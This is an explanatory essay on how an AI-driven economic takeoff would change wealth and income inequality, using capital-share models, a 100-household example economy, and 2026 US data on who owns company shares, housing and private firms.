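# How an AI-driven economic takeoff would distribute wealth among individuals

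## What wealth inequality measures and what a takeoff would change

A person's wealth, or net worth, is the market value of what they own minus what they owe. Income is what they receive over a year, as wages from work or as profits, interest, dividends and rent from what they own. Most people today live mainly on wages, which are still the larger part of all income, while a small minority owns most of the companies. Advanced AI might change that. The question is who would own the result if machines did most of the work and output grew many times faster than it does now.

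The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets, and the labour share is the rest, which pays for work. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell's essay on inequality after automation, says that the capital share in the developed world has historically moved between 20 and 40 percent. How far it would rise in a takeoff depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital replaces labour. The two are gross substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and gross complements if it is below 1.

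A takeoff is a period in which automation by AI and robots raises economic growth far above the modern norm of a few percent a year. *AI and Our Economic Future*, by the economist Charles Jones, notes that the United States has grown at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. At that pace, output doubles every 35 years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as world output in a year exceeding 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, so a quick recovery from a crash does not count. At 30 percent a year, output doubles in about two years and eight months. A takeoff could be slower, but 30 percent is a useful figure for the extreme case.

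Economists do not generally expect a takeoff. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which closed in February 2026, the median economist forecast growth of about 3.5 percent a year even if AI outperformed all humans at many tasks by 2030. Jones thinks acceleration is distinctly possible but expects "weak links", the steps that still need a person, to slow it. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. One can study who would own the wealth from a takeoff without settling how likely a takeoff is.

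Full automation means that machines can do every task in production at least as cheaply as people. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from a weaker premise, that computers could replicate any human work given enough computing power, without requiring that they do it as cheaply as people. Some tasks might then stay with people because the computing power is worth more elsewhere, as Restrepo points out. People could also keep working under full automation, though production would not need them. Full automation and a takeoff do not have to happen together. Erdil and Besiroglu describe earlier models in which nearly everything is automated but growth stays limited because the few remaining human tasks constrain production.

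### An economy of 100 households

In a simple example, 100 households own everything in their economy, with no foreign investors and no state property. Total income is 100 a year, of which 60 is wages and 40 is capital income. Every household earns the same wage, 0.6. Total wealth is 600, so capital income is a return of 6.7 percent before any change in prices. The income column below assumes that everyone earns this return.

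| Households | Company shares | Other assets | Wealth | Share of wealth | Wealth per household | Yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 33.3% | 200 | 13.9 |
| Next 49 | 147 | 238 | 385 | 64.2% | 7.9 | 55.1 |
| Bottom 50 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 2.5% | 0.3 | 31.0 |
| All 100 | 300 | 300 | 600 | 100% | 6 | 100 |

The figures are rounded from recent US proportions. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) cites Federal Reserve figures showing that the top 1 percent hold 32.5 percent of household wealth and the bottom half hold 2.3 percent. *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the richest 1 percent own more than half of stock wealth. *Oregon's Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains* (Megaw, 2026) puts total US household wealth at $195.9 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. That is roughly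 six times the country's yearly output. The capital share of 40 percent is at the top of Trammell's historical range.

The example's equal wages are a simplification. Its top fifth takes about 35 percent of all income, while the highest-earning fifth of US households took 52 percent in 2024, according to *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, by the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026). The simplification is useful because it makes every gap in income come from a gap in ownership, and a takeoff would make ownership decisive.

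### Three ways to put a number on it

A top share is the fraction of all wealth owned by the richest 10, 1 or 0.1 percent. In the example, the top 1 percent share is 33.3 percent.

The Gini coefficient uses the whole distribution. It is the average gap between two households' fortunes, taken over all possible pairs, divided by twice the average fortune. It is 0 if every household has the same wealth and, in a large population, very nearly 1 if one household has everything. In the example, the average gap is 7.6 and the average fortune is 6, which gives a Gini of 0.63. Trammell's figure for US wealth is 0.75. The example's Gini is lower mainly because it treats the 49 households in the middle as identical, when in reality the upper ones own far more than the lower ones.

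These two measures can respond differently to the same change. Suppose the bottom 50 households lost all their wealth to the next 49. The top 1 percent share would stay at 33.3 percent, and the Gini would rise only from 0.63 to 0.66. Half the population would have nothing, but the Gini would change little because those households had so little to lose.

Neither works well at the very top either, where economists look at the shape of the distribution. Above some high level of wealth, the number of people richer than a given amount tends to fall as a fixed power of that amount, a pattern called a Pareto tail. If the power is 2, doubling the threshold leaves a quarter as many people above it. Tail inequality is the inverse of the power, 0.5 in this case, and the closer it is to 1, the larger the share of wealth the very richest hold. Recent US figures show why the tail needs a separate measure.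 Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, reports from Federal Reserve data that the wealth of the top 0.1 percent has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1 percent grew 68 percent.

### How wealth changes from one year to the next

For any household, the following holds as a matter of bookkeeping:

**next year's wealth = this year's wealth × (1 + return) + earnings − consumption − net taxes**

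The return is the income and price gains from a household's assets over a year, as a percentage of the assets' value. Earnings are pay for work. Net taxes are taxes minus what the household receives from the state, so they are negative for many households. Gifts and inheritances would need a further term, but they only move wealth from one household to another.

The identity implies that fast growth alone does not change wealth shares. They change only if households differ in at least one of its terms. Suppose wages have disappeared, and every household earns the same return, consumes the same fraction of its wealth and pays the same fraction in net taxes. Every fortune then grows at the same rate. After a decade of 30 percent annual growth, every household is nearly 14 times richer, and the richest still holds 33.3 percent of all wealth. Trammell gives much the same list of conditions for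 inequality to stabilize after full automation (equal tax rates, equal saving rates, equal returns and no shocks to anyone's wealth) and doubts that the conditions on saving and returns would hold.

Wages currently reduce wealth inequality because savings from them add proportionally more to small fortunes than to large ones. A household in the bottom half with wealth of 0.3 that saves a tenth of its wage, or 0.06, increases its wealth by 20 percent in a year. The same saving increases the richest household's wealth by only 0.03 percent. Without earnings, this equalising effect would disappear. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) finds that in every canonical model of automation and growth, labour's share of income falls toward zero once automation is advanced enough.

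A takeoff would also change the other terms. This year's wealth changes as soon as investors expect the takeoff, because they reprice assets in advance. The effect varies because households own very different assets. In the example, the richest household has three-quarters of its wealth in company shares, while the bottom half has a fifth. Returns would probably rise. Trammell expects interest rates many times higher than 5 percent in a fully automated world, and thinks the rich would keep earning higher returns than the poor, since some of the best investments are open only to large investors.

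Consumption matters more when households have no wages to pay for it. A household in the bottom half could live off its wealth for about six months at its present spending. The richest household could cover that same spending more than twenty times over from its capital income alone.

Rich countries generally tax dividends and capital gains at lower effective rates than wages. If income moved from wages to capital and tax law did not change, revenue would shrink relative to the economy while more people needed support. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) include a higher capital share of income among their scenarios for US federal debt, and say policy might have to address the taxation and ownership of capital.

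We can therefore estimate the outcome one term at a time. We start with the capital share, then consider who owns which assets at the start and how prices and new companies change the value of those holdings. Next, we examine how differences in returns and saving widen wealth gaps, and what chances people have if they start with little. We can check the answer to some extent against published models and earlier periods of fast growth. Finally, we consider whether ownership claims would survive at all and what governments would tax and hand out, since either could overturn the estimate.

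### Income inequality is a different thing

Income inequality can rise sharply while wealth inequality stays the same, and the most common mistake in this subject is to read a forecast about income as a forecast about wealth. In the example, wages are equal and everyone earns the same return, so the Gini coefficient for income is the capital share times the Gini for wealth, or 0.4 × 0.63 ≈ 0.25. If the capital share rises to 1 while nobody buys or sells anything, the Gini for income rises from about 0.25 to 0.63 and the Gini for wealth stays at 0.63.

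Trammell does the same calculation with US numbers. The Gini is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, so if everyone's assets became equally productive and all income went to capital, the income Gini would rise to around 0.75. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, likewise assume that capital stays as unequally distributed as it is now, so income inequality rises as capital's share of total income grows. This argument is sound for income, but it gives no reason to think that the top 1 percent's share of wealth would rise above a third. That would require unequal returns, unequal saving or uneven changes in asset prices.

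It is also an error to take an unchanged wealth share as a sign that nothing has happened. Most people's main asset is their ability to work. Wealth statistics leave out human wealth, the present value of a person's future earnings from work, because nobody can sell their future wages on a market. Discounted at 6.7 percent, a wage of 0.6 that lasted forever would be worth 9, thirty times the ordinary wealth of a household in the bottom half. Human wealth across all 100 households comes to 900, more than all the companies, houses and land together. If automation ended wages, that 900 would vanish, but the top 1 percent's share of ordinary wealth would still be 33.3 percent.

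### Shares, living standards and power

Wealth shares measure each household's fraction of total wealth, not the size of the total, so a household's share can collapse while its living standard improves. In Restrepo's model, for example, the labour share of income goes to zero, yet wages are on average higher than before human-level AI arrived, because a worker's labour still saves some costly computing power.

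Suppose output in the example grows tenfold, wages double, and ownership stays the same. The bottom 50 households then receive 60 in wages and 22 in capital income. Their total income rises from 31 to 82, but their share of all income falls from 31 percent to 8. Someone who cares about poverty could therefore consider the change an improvement, while someone who cares about equality could consider it a setback, even if they agree on the facts.

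Even with no wages, the bottom half could in principle match its present income from its 2.5 percent of capital once output had grown 12.4-fold, which takes a little under ten years at 30 percent growth. I would not rely on this, because these households would have to get through those years without selling their assets. The group average also hides the roughly one in four Americans who, according to Trammell, have no wealth or owe more than they own. And growth cannot increase the supply of some goods, such as the world's most beautiful beach, to take one of Trammell's examples. For those goods, a household's living standard depends on its relative wealth, not its absolute wealth.

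Power is also distinct from wealth. A family that owns shares through a pension fund has no say in how the company is run, while a founder with special voting rights can control a company with a minority of its shares. Wealth also buys political influence. Krugman thinks AI is arriving in an already strongly oligarchic American economy, where the concentration of wealth is both a cause and an effect of policies that favour a tiny elite. Some scholars argue that democracy spread because industry needed masses of workers, so people whom production no longer needs would eventually lose their political voice too. Trammell replies that power can also rest on the capacity to do damage, which might stay widely spread, and that a society could deliberately preserve enough of this capacity to give everyone a say, though that seems fragile to rely on. The distinction between wealth and power matters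 for policy. A tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally, could even up what people are able to buy, but in Trammell's view only spreading the capital itself would spread the power that comes with it.

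## Estimating how much income goes to owners of capital

To estimate the capital share, economists use a production function, a formula for how much output an economy gets from given amounts of capital and labour. The usual one for this purpose assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, stays the same however much capital there is:

**Y = [a·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·(A·L)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))**

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. A is labour-saving technology, which lets one worker do the work of several, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital relative to labour. The elasticity σ is the percentage by which firms increase machines per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of renting machines. When σ is exactly 1, the formula is undefined, so economists use its limit, the Cobb–Douglas function, in which adding capital does not change the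 shares of income going to capital and labour.

Suppose competition makes firms pay for each worker and each machine what the last one adds to output. Capital income divided by labour income then equals

**a/(1−a) × (K/(A·L))^((σ−1)/σ)**

So if technology stays fixed and capital per worker multiplies by k, the ratio of capital income to labour income multiplies by k^((σ−1)/σ).

In the example economy of 100 households, the ratio of capital income to labor income starts at 40/60, or 0.67. If capital per worker grows tenfold and σ is 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio is multiplied by the square root of 10, or 3.16. It rises to 2.11, which is a capital share of 68 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other values of σ. The calculation assumes that all 600 of wealth is capital that people can build more of at an unchanged price, and that each household's fraction of total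 wealth stays the same.

| σ | Capital share | Total wages | Capital income | Return on capital | Bottom 50's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 60 | 40 | 6.7% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 146 | 10 | 0.2% | 47% |
| 1 | 40% | 151 | 100 | 1.7% | 31% |
| 2 | 68% | 112 | 236 | 3.9% | 18% |
| 5 | 81% | 80 | 336 | 5.6% | 12% |

With σ at 0.5, owners have ten times as much capital but earn a quarter of what they did before. Trammell compares this to wells in a desert. One owner who digs another well earns more, but if every owner keeps digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls faster than the quantity rises, and the gains go to the people who drink it. With σ above 1, the return on each unit of capital falls more slowly than the quantity of capital rises, so owners' total income grows faster than wages. Wages rise in every row because more equipment makes each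 worker more productive, but σ determines whether owners or workers get most of the increase in total income.

Holding technology fixed is a strong assumption. Capital per worker has multiplied many times since industrialisation began, and with σ at 0.5 and fixed technology, the capital share should have fallen almost to nothing. It did not, and the standard explanation is that technology, A, also improved. If A doubles, so that each worker can handle twice as many machines, then doubling the machines leaves K/(A·L) and the capital share unchanged.

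### Piketty's claim about the past

Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. This widens income gaps only if capital keeps earning well as it accumulates. Piketty's argument therefore required σ to be above 1, and he held that it had been for centuries. His evidence was that in the middle of the twentieth century, Britain and France had less capital relative to output than they had before or have now. Capital also took a smaller share of income in that period, whereas its share should have been larger if σ were below 1.

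Trammell regards this as weak support for so large a claim, because governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years and the wars had destroyed much of it, which may have left workers able to use new machines as fast as firms could replace the old ones. In 2014 the economist Matthew Rognlie objected to the measurements themselves. Part of what capital earns only replaces equipment that wears out, so it makes nobody richer. Housing is also a poor guide to whether machines can replace workers, because a house provides shelter with hardly any labour. According to Trammell's summary, once Rognlie adjusted for depreciation and changes in the price of capital goods, and excluded housing, the capital stock and the capital share in the two countries moved in opposite directions, as they would if σ were below 1.

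Direct estimates of σ mostly support the critics, though they vary widely. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. It found that the estimates differ mainly because researchers model technological change differently, which is unsurprising because a rise in A can hide the effect of a rise in K. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. Correcting for publication bias and two weaknesses in method lowered the average to 0.3. In the example, tenfold capital with fixed technology would lower the capital share from 40 to 34 percent at a σ of 0.9, and to less than 1 percent at 0.3.

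Two of Trammell's other arguments do not depend on these estimates. First, inventors mostly try to save labour, which would be odd if labour were not the scarce input. In an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, making the robots 1 percent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better. Second, growth in the richest countries has been roughly steady for centuries. If capital could already have replaced labour on a large scale, accumulation alone would have sustained growth, and each improvement in technology should have raised the growth rate permanently. The second argument seems harder to answer, and together with the estimates it makes a σ below 1 the better description of the past.

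### Why full automation could raise σ

Trammell, writing with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, accepts this criticism of Piketty but argues that full automation would make Piketty's assumption true. Workers can use only so much equipment (a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands), and this has kept capital accumulation from widening income gaps without limit. Robots that need no operator would still be useful when there were already many of them, so the share of income going to their owners would approach 100 percent.

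Restrepo reaches the same limit from a model of individual tasks. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed without holding growth back. Energy, food and science are his likely examples of bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. As computing power grows, firms eventually automate all the bottlenecks, since leaving even one to a fixed number of people would stop the expansion. At that point capital and labour no longer multiply each other's output. They add to it separately:

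**output = value of a unit of computing × (all computing power + the computing power that would replace all workers)**

This is the simplest case, in which all work is a bottleneck. The elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, σ in the production function, has become infinite. A worker earns the value of the computing power they save, and labour's share of income is the second term in the brackets divided by the sum of both. Supplementary work that stays with people cannot raise labour's share above that ratio, because firms would automate any such work that cost more than the computing needed to do it.

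Restrepo's figures allow a rough estimate of how far away this limit is. He cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers. Eight billion brains would come to between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27, so computing would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8 million-fold to match them. It grew a thousandfold from 1980 to 2007, and at that pace matching them would take roughly 45 to 60 years. Computing might grow far faster in a takeoff, and copying a job may take much less computing than copying a brain. Either would bring the date closer. The limit describes only where the labour share ends up, so people could still earn a large part of all income for decades.

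### What could keep the labour share high

A single essential task that machines cannot do might be enough to keep labour's share of income high. Suppose a product takes a hundred steps and machines learn to do 99 of them almost for free. Output then depends on how many people can do the last step, and almost all the revenue goes to them. Economists call this the Baumol effect. The first row below the starting point in the table shows this case, in which abundant capital makes labour more valuable. Trammell acknowledges that, on this view, AI that was excellent at most work could raise the labour share.

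People may also want some services precisely because a human provides them, such as a concert. Trammell's essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* shows how little of this preference it would take. Let a person's satisfaction be

**u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))**

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people at most 1, so the preference for people is weak. Now hold human services at 1 and let machine-made goods multiply. Prices follow what one more unit of each is worth to the buyer. When K is 1, labour receives 9 percent of spending. At 5 it receives 52 percent, and at 10 it receives 99 percent. By then another robot-made meal is worth almost nothing, while another hour of live music is worth as much as it ever was.

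The essay nevertheless concludes that the labour share will probably fall towards zero. Natural beaches and patented products would stay scarce along with human services, and the income from them goes to owners. Military spending may never reach a point where more is useless, because each side wants to outdo the other. Human services also take time to enjoy. Someone who prefers driverless taxis would not take one with a driver even for free, and people may come to feel the same way about much human entertainment. Wages in US arts, entertainment and recreation are currently less than 0.6 percent of GDP. Even if that share grew, a few star performers might collect most of it, which would do little for the typical worker.

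None of this shows how strongly people will prefer human workers once machines do everything else well. Childcare, teaching and nursing employ far more people than concerts do, and it is hard to say how many parents or patients would accept a machine that was better at the job.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could make σ greater than 1 and so raise the capital share, but points out that a rising share need not approach 100 percent. For that, he argues, either capital and labour must be perfect substitutes or capital must grow without limit. But the first condition also depends on the second. With perfect substitutes, a worker would still earn what it costs to rent a machine that could do the same job, as in Restrepo's model. In the example economy, ten times as much capital would then give a capital share of 87 percent, and the share would approach 100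 percent only if capital kept growing without limit.

The outcome therefore depends mostly on the second condition, that capital grows without limit. People invest only while the return compensates them for waiting, and Albrecht suggests that they need 3 to 5 percent a year after depreciation. In the example economy with σ at 2, the return falls from 6.7 percent towards 2.7 percent as capital accumulates. If savers require 4 percent, they stop adding capital once it reaches nine times its initial level, and the capital share settles at 67 percent. If they accept 3 percent, they stop at 144 times, with a share of 89 percent. If they accept 2.5 percent, they never stop, and the share approaches 100 percent. A small difference in the return savers require therefore changes the final capital share, and Albrecht is right that Trammell moves too quickly from easy substitution to a labour share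 of zero. Albrecht thinks that the capital share might stop at 70 or 80 percent.

His further point about depreciation is less convincing. The most advanced AI hardware may lose 30 percent of its value in a year, so an investor who requires 3 percent for waiting would need a gross return of 33 percent, no matter how much hardware already existed. But much of that loss occurs because newer chips do more for the same money, which also lets the next year's savings buy more computing. Wear is a greater obstacle to growth than obsolescence because it destroys capacity without making replacements cheaper.

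These objections also lose some of their force in a takeoff. If people remained essential to making most things, output could hardly grow by 30 percent a year for long. If returns fell below what savers require, the stock of machines would stop growing. The conditions that protect the labour share would therefore tend to prevent a takeoff or end it. Demand for human services is an exception because, as Trammell notes, robots could build more robots quickly even while consumers spent most of their money on things that only people can provide.

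### When owners no longer need workers' savings

Albrecht asks whether owners would want to keep investing. They might also be unable to afford it once wages fell, because workers' savings pay for part of today's investment. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) work out when automation can pay for itself. Their model has three inputs: physical capital, human labour and "artificial labour", meaning AI that does a worker's job but that someone can own and build more of. Their "breakaway" is the point at which savings out of the income from physical capital and artificial labour cover the whole cost of maintaining the machines and automating more tasks.

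Suppose that capital income in the example economy is 40, that people save half of it, and that maintaining the machines and extending automation costs 25 a year. Savings from capital income cover 20 of that cost, and the other 5 has to come out of wages. If automation then raises capital income to 50 while total income stays at 100, savings from capital income cover the full 25 and nothing has to come from wages. This would still be true if total income fell to 95, as long as 50 of it went to capital. Edhan and Hellman prove more generally that automation can bring breakaway closer even when it lowers output, because it moves income to the people who own the machines.

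Wages are a separate matter in their model. More artificial labour raises total wages if it is a poor enough substitute for human labour and lowers them if it is a good one. If physical capital receives 40 percent of income, total wages fall when the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is above 2.5. Wages never fell in the table above because it has only one kind of capital, and more of it always helps the workers who use it, whereas artificial labour competes with them directly.

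Total wages could also shrink mainly because fewer people have jobs. In the model, a job disappears only when machines can do all of its core tasks. If machines could do 95 percent of tasks, chosen at random, people would still hold 40 percent of jobs with ten core tasks. Pay in the remaining jobs might hold steady or rise even as total labour income fell. Because the tasks within a real job require similar skills, they are not automated at random, and whole occupations would probably disappear sooner than this suggests.

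Edhan and Hellman assume that people save a fixed fraction of each kind of income, and their condition for breakaway does not specify when it would happen. But the condition shows that the capital share affects how fast a takeoff happens as well as how its gains are divided.

### What the recent fall in the US labour share means

The labour share in US business outside farming was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a different measure, pay and benefits as a percentage of gross domestic income, and reports that it is on course to stay below half for a full year for the first time since 1929.

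Most of this fall happened before today's AI, so it is not good evidence that the shift Trammell predicts has begun. The labour share was 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*) and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*), so most of the 11-point drop came before people could use AI chatbots at work. The investment firm PIMCO observes that since the late 1990s the share has fallen after each major recession and not recovered in the expansion that followed, and it lists the decline of unions among the causes.

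The latest drop also has a simpler explanation than automation, which is that prices rose faster than labour costs. The labour share is the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the price of that unit. The August release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows unit labour costs rising at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the second quarter and the price of output rising at 7.0 percent. That gap is enough to lower the share from 53.7 percent in the first quarter to about 53.0, close to the 52.9 percent that the bureau first published. Productivity was 2.2 percent higher than a year earlier, almost exactly its average growth rate since 1947. If machines had replaced workers on a large scale, output per hour should have grown faster than that.

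The third quarter looks somewhat different. *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that unit labour costs fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent, as one would expect if AI had begun to save labour. One quarter is too little evidence, though, because productivity also grew at a rate of 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and then slowed to 1.6 percent. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve has seen "relatively little displacement" of workers so far (Reuters, 2026). AI may already have contributed to the fall in the labour share through the profits of a few large companies, but the total share cannot show how much.

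A labour share of 52.8 percent implies a capital share of 47 percent, above the 40 percent in the example economy. The official series covers only about three-quarters of GDP, leaving out government, non-profit institutions and households, and it counts capital income before depreciation. It also treats the self-employed as earning the same hourly pay as employees, because the accounts don't list their labour income separately. With tenfold capital and σ at 2, starting from 47 percent instead of 40 would raise the final capital share only slightly, from 68 percent to 74.

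### How to choose σ

Past data cannot supply the σ of a takeoff because they describe machines that needed people to run them, so the choice has to be based on what machines can do in a given scenario. If people remain essential to most production, a σ of 1 is a practical choice. The true value is probably lower, but labour-saving technology has long offset the difference, keeping the capital share roughly stable, as it would be with a σ of 1. If machines can do nearly everything, σ should be well above 1. Values of 2 and 5 give capital shares of 68 and 81 percent after a tenfold rise in capital per worker, and 87 and 96 percent after a hundredfold rise. Both values are judgements rather than measurements, but the choice between them matters less than whether σ exceeds 1. In the tenfold case, raising σ from 1 to 2 adds 28 points to the capital share, while raising it from 2 to 5 adds only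 13.

Later data could show that the choice of σ was wrong, because the same rule can be used to infer σ from changes in capital per worker and the capital share. Suppose capital per worker doubles and the capital share rises from 40 to 50 percent. The ratio of capital to labour income then rises by half, which implies a σ of about 2.4. If the share had instead fallen to 30 percent, σ would be about 0.6. The estimate should subtract depreciation first, especially for short-lived AI hardware, and should compare industries that use AI heavily with industries that do not. Otherwise, higher profits from weak competition would look like easy substitution of capital for labour.

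The market for computing power may give an earlier sign. If the rental price falls by less than half when the amount in use doubles, total spending on computing power rises, as it would if machines could readily take over more work. If the price falls by more than half with each doubling while pay rises in the jobs that machines still cannot do, human labor still limits output and a σ of 2 is too high.

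## Establishing who owns what before the takeoff

The capital share determines how much income goes to owners, but we also need to know who those owners are. For the United States, the best regular source is the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*, which divide national totals for each kind of asset and debt among households using a detailed survey that the Fed runs every three years.

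The table shows how wealth and company shares were distributed in the second quarter of 2026. Each group's share of wealth is the figure Beren lists from the accounts. The figures for company shares, which include mutual funds, combine three reports of Federal Reserve data. International Business Times reports that the top 1 percent held 50.9 percent of the total, Osmonbekov gives the dollar amounts within that group, and Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) puts the richest tenth's share at about 87 percent. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows how much of each group's wealth is in company shares.

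| Households | Share of all wealth | Share of company shares | Company shares as part of own wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 15.0% | 25% | 58% |
| Rest of top 1% | 17.5% | 26% | 51% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | 36% | 34% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | 12% | 14% |
| Bottom 50% | 2.3% | about 1% | 9–17% |

The top 1 percent holds 32.5 percent of wealth, its highest share since the series began in 1989. A household needed at least $12 million to be in this group at the end of 2025, according to CT Mirror (2026). The top 0.1 percent is about 137,000 households, averaging $204 million each.

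The bottom row gives a range because two sources report different figures. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) shows the bottom half holding 1.1 percent in the first quarter, while International Business Times reports 0.6 percent for the second. A fall that large in three months looks more like a revision or a mistake than a real change, and it hardly matters which figure is right for an estimate of this kind.

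The accounts list workplace retirement plans separately, so the table overstates how concentrated company ownership is. The top 1 percent hold only about 12 percent of the money in plans with individual worker accounts. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 99th to 99.9th* (2026) gives 10.6 percent for that group, and the matching series for the top 0.1 percent adds 1.2 percent. Osmonbekov's dollar figures imply that these plans hold roughly $16 trillion. If two-thirds of that is in shares, the top 1 percent's share of all company ownership falls from 51 percent to about 45 percent.

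### Companies and houses

Two households with the same wealth could fare very differently in a takeoff if one owns shares and the other owns a house. The top 1 percent have about $6.7 trillion in real estate, which is 11 percent of their wealth. For the poorest half of Americans, real estate is about half of their wealth, according to Trammell.

Trammell argues that a cheap house is less suited to benefit from automation than almost any other asset. Nobody needs it to make computers, robots or energy, and the very rich will not want it as a luxury. Solar panels and robot factories need space, but little of an ordinary home's price is for space. The median US house costs $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Buyers mostly pay for the building, which slowly wears out, and for being close to other people.

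This is convincing about production but less so about prices. If a takeoff made many people richer, they might bid against each other for homes in the places they like, as people do now. But much of the value of living near a city comes from its jobs, and would disappear with them. Rising house prices can shift wealth shares. Kuhn and Ríos-Rull (2025), in *Income and Wealth Inequality in the United States*, find that the top 1 percent's share fell from 39 percent in 2016 to 35 percent in 2022 because house prices rose strongly, which mostly helped the middle class.

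The example economy of 100 households shows how much the mix of assets each household owns could matter. Companies and other assets are each worth 300 and each earn 20 a year. If company profits grow tenfold while earnings from other assets stay the same, capital income rises to 220. The richest household receives 103 of this, or 47 percent, and the bottom half receives 1.3 percent. If earnings from all assets had grown at the same rate, these shares would have been 33.3 and 2.5 percent. As profits keep growing, the division of capital income approaches the division of company shares, 50 percent for the richest household and 1 percent for the bottom half. How much of this appears immediately in share prices also depends on interest rates.

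Trammell estimates that the Gini coefficient for publicly traded shares is well over 0.9, compared with 0.75 for all wealth. The estimate for shares starts from 2023 figures, in which the wealthiest 1 percent own 54 percent of the shares, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, the next 40 percent own 6 percent and the bottom half own 1 percent. If everyone within each group owned the same amount, the Gini would be 0.90. This is a lower bound, because replacing everyone's holdings with their group's average can never raise the Gini. Trammell says it is not a lower bound, since making each of two groups more equal can raise the Gini for both together, but this kind of averaging is an exception. The broader category in the table above, which includes private corporations, gives a lower bound of 0.87.

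The same method suggests that 0.75 is too low for household wealth. It gives 0.75 when applied to the wealth column of the table, but it ignores differences within the five groups, so the true figure must be higher. Kuhn and Ríos-Rull calculate 0.83 from the 2022 survey. Trammell originally used 0.83 too, from a UBS report, but suspected an error and replaced the figure after the report went offline. The original figure was probably about right for US households.

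Kuhn and Ríos-Rull find an income Gini of 0.61, far above Trammell's 0.42. Their figure may be unusually high because the 2022 survey asked about income in 2021. Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026) points out that realised capital gains that year were the highest since at least 1979. The choice of data affects the forecast. If all income went to capital, the income Gini would rise from 0.42 to 0.75 on Trammell's numbers and from 0.61 to 0.83 on the survey's, which is a smaller increase but a more unequal outcome.

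### Companies that ordinary savers cannot buy

Private firms held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now, by Trammell's calculation. The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in its technology and other intangible assets. Outsiders find these assets hard to value, so small investors offer less for the shares than a large investor who can inspect the business. Publishing enough detail to reassure small investors could reveal the technology. Trammell adds that companies would have even less reason to go public in a very unequal world, since most people would have little money to invest.

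The figure compares the value of closely held shares with the assets of non-financial corporations, so higher valuations could raise it even if private firms' share of the country's business didn't grow. Closely held companies also include family firms with no connection to AI. The rise therefore doesn't measure how much of the AI industry is closed to public investors.

Some successful private companies eventually sell shares to the public. Trammell used xAI as an example of a company that retirement savers could not invest in directly. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which went public in 2026. But by the time a company goes public, its founders, early employees and private investors have already collected the gains from its fastest growth. Retirement savers can own some private companies indirectly through public companies that hold stakes in them, such as Microsoft, though savers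 get only part of the gain this way.

Private ownership would make the example economy more unequal even if the richest household started with the same total. Suppose 60 of the 300 in company shares is in private firms, and the richest household owns 48 of that and 102 of the public shares. If profits at private firms grow twice as much as profits at public ones, the household's portion of all company income rises from 50 to 55 percent.

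### Counting future wages as wealth

For most people, the largest loss in a takeoff would be of something that none of these figures include, their human wealth. If a wage w continues forever and the return on other investments is r, it is

**human wealth = w / r**

In the example, future wages are worth 900, as calculated earlier, and adding the 600 of ordinary wealth gives a total of 1,500. The richest household has 200 in assets and 9 in future wages, which is 13.9 percent of the total. The bottom half has 15 in assets and 450 in future wages, or 31.0 percent. These percentages match their shares of income in the example's first table because the calculation values wages and assets at the same rate of return.

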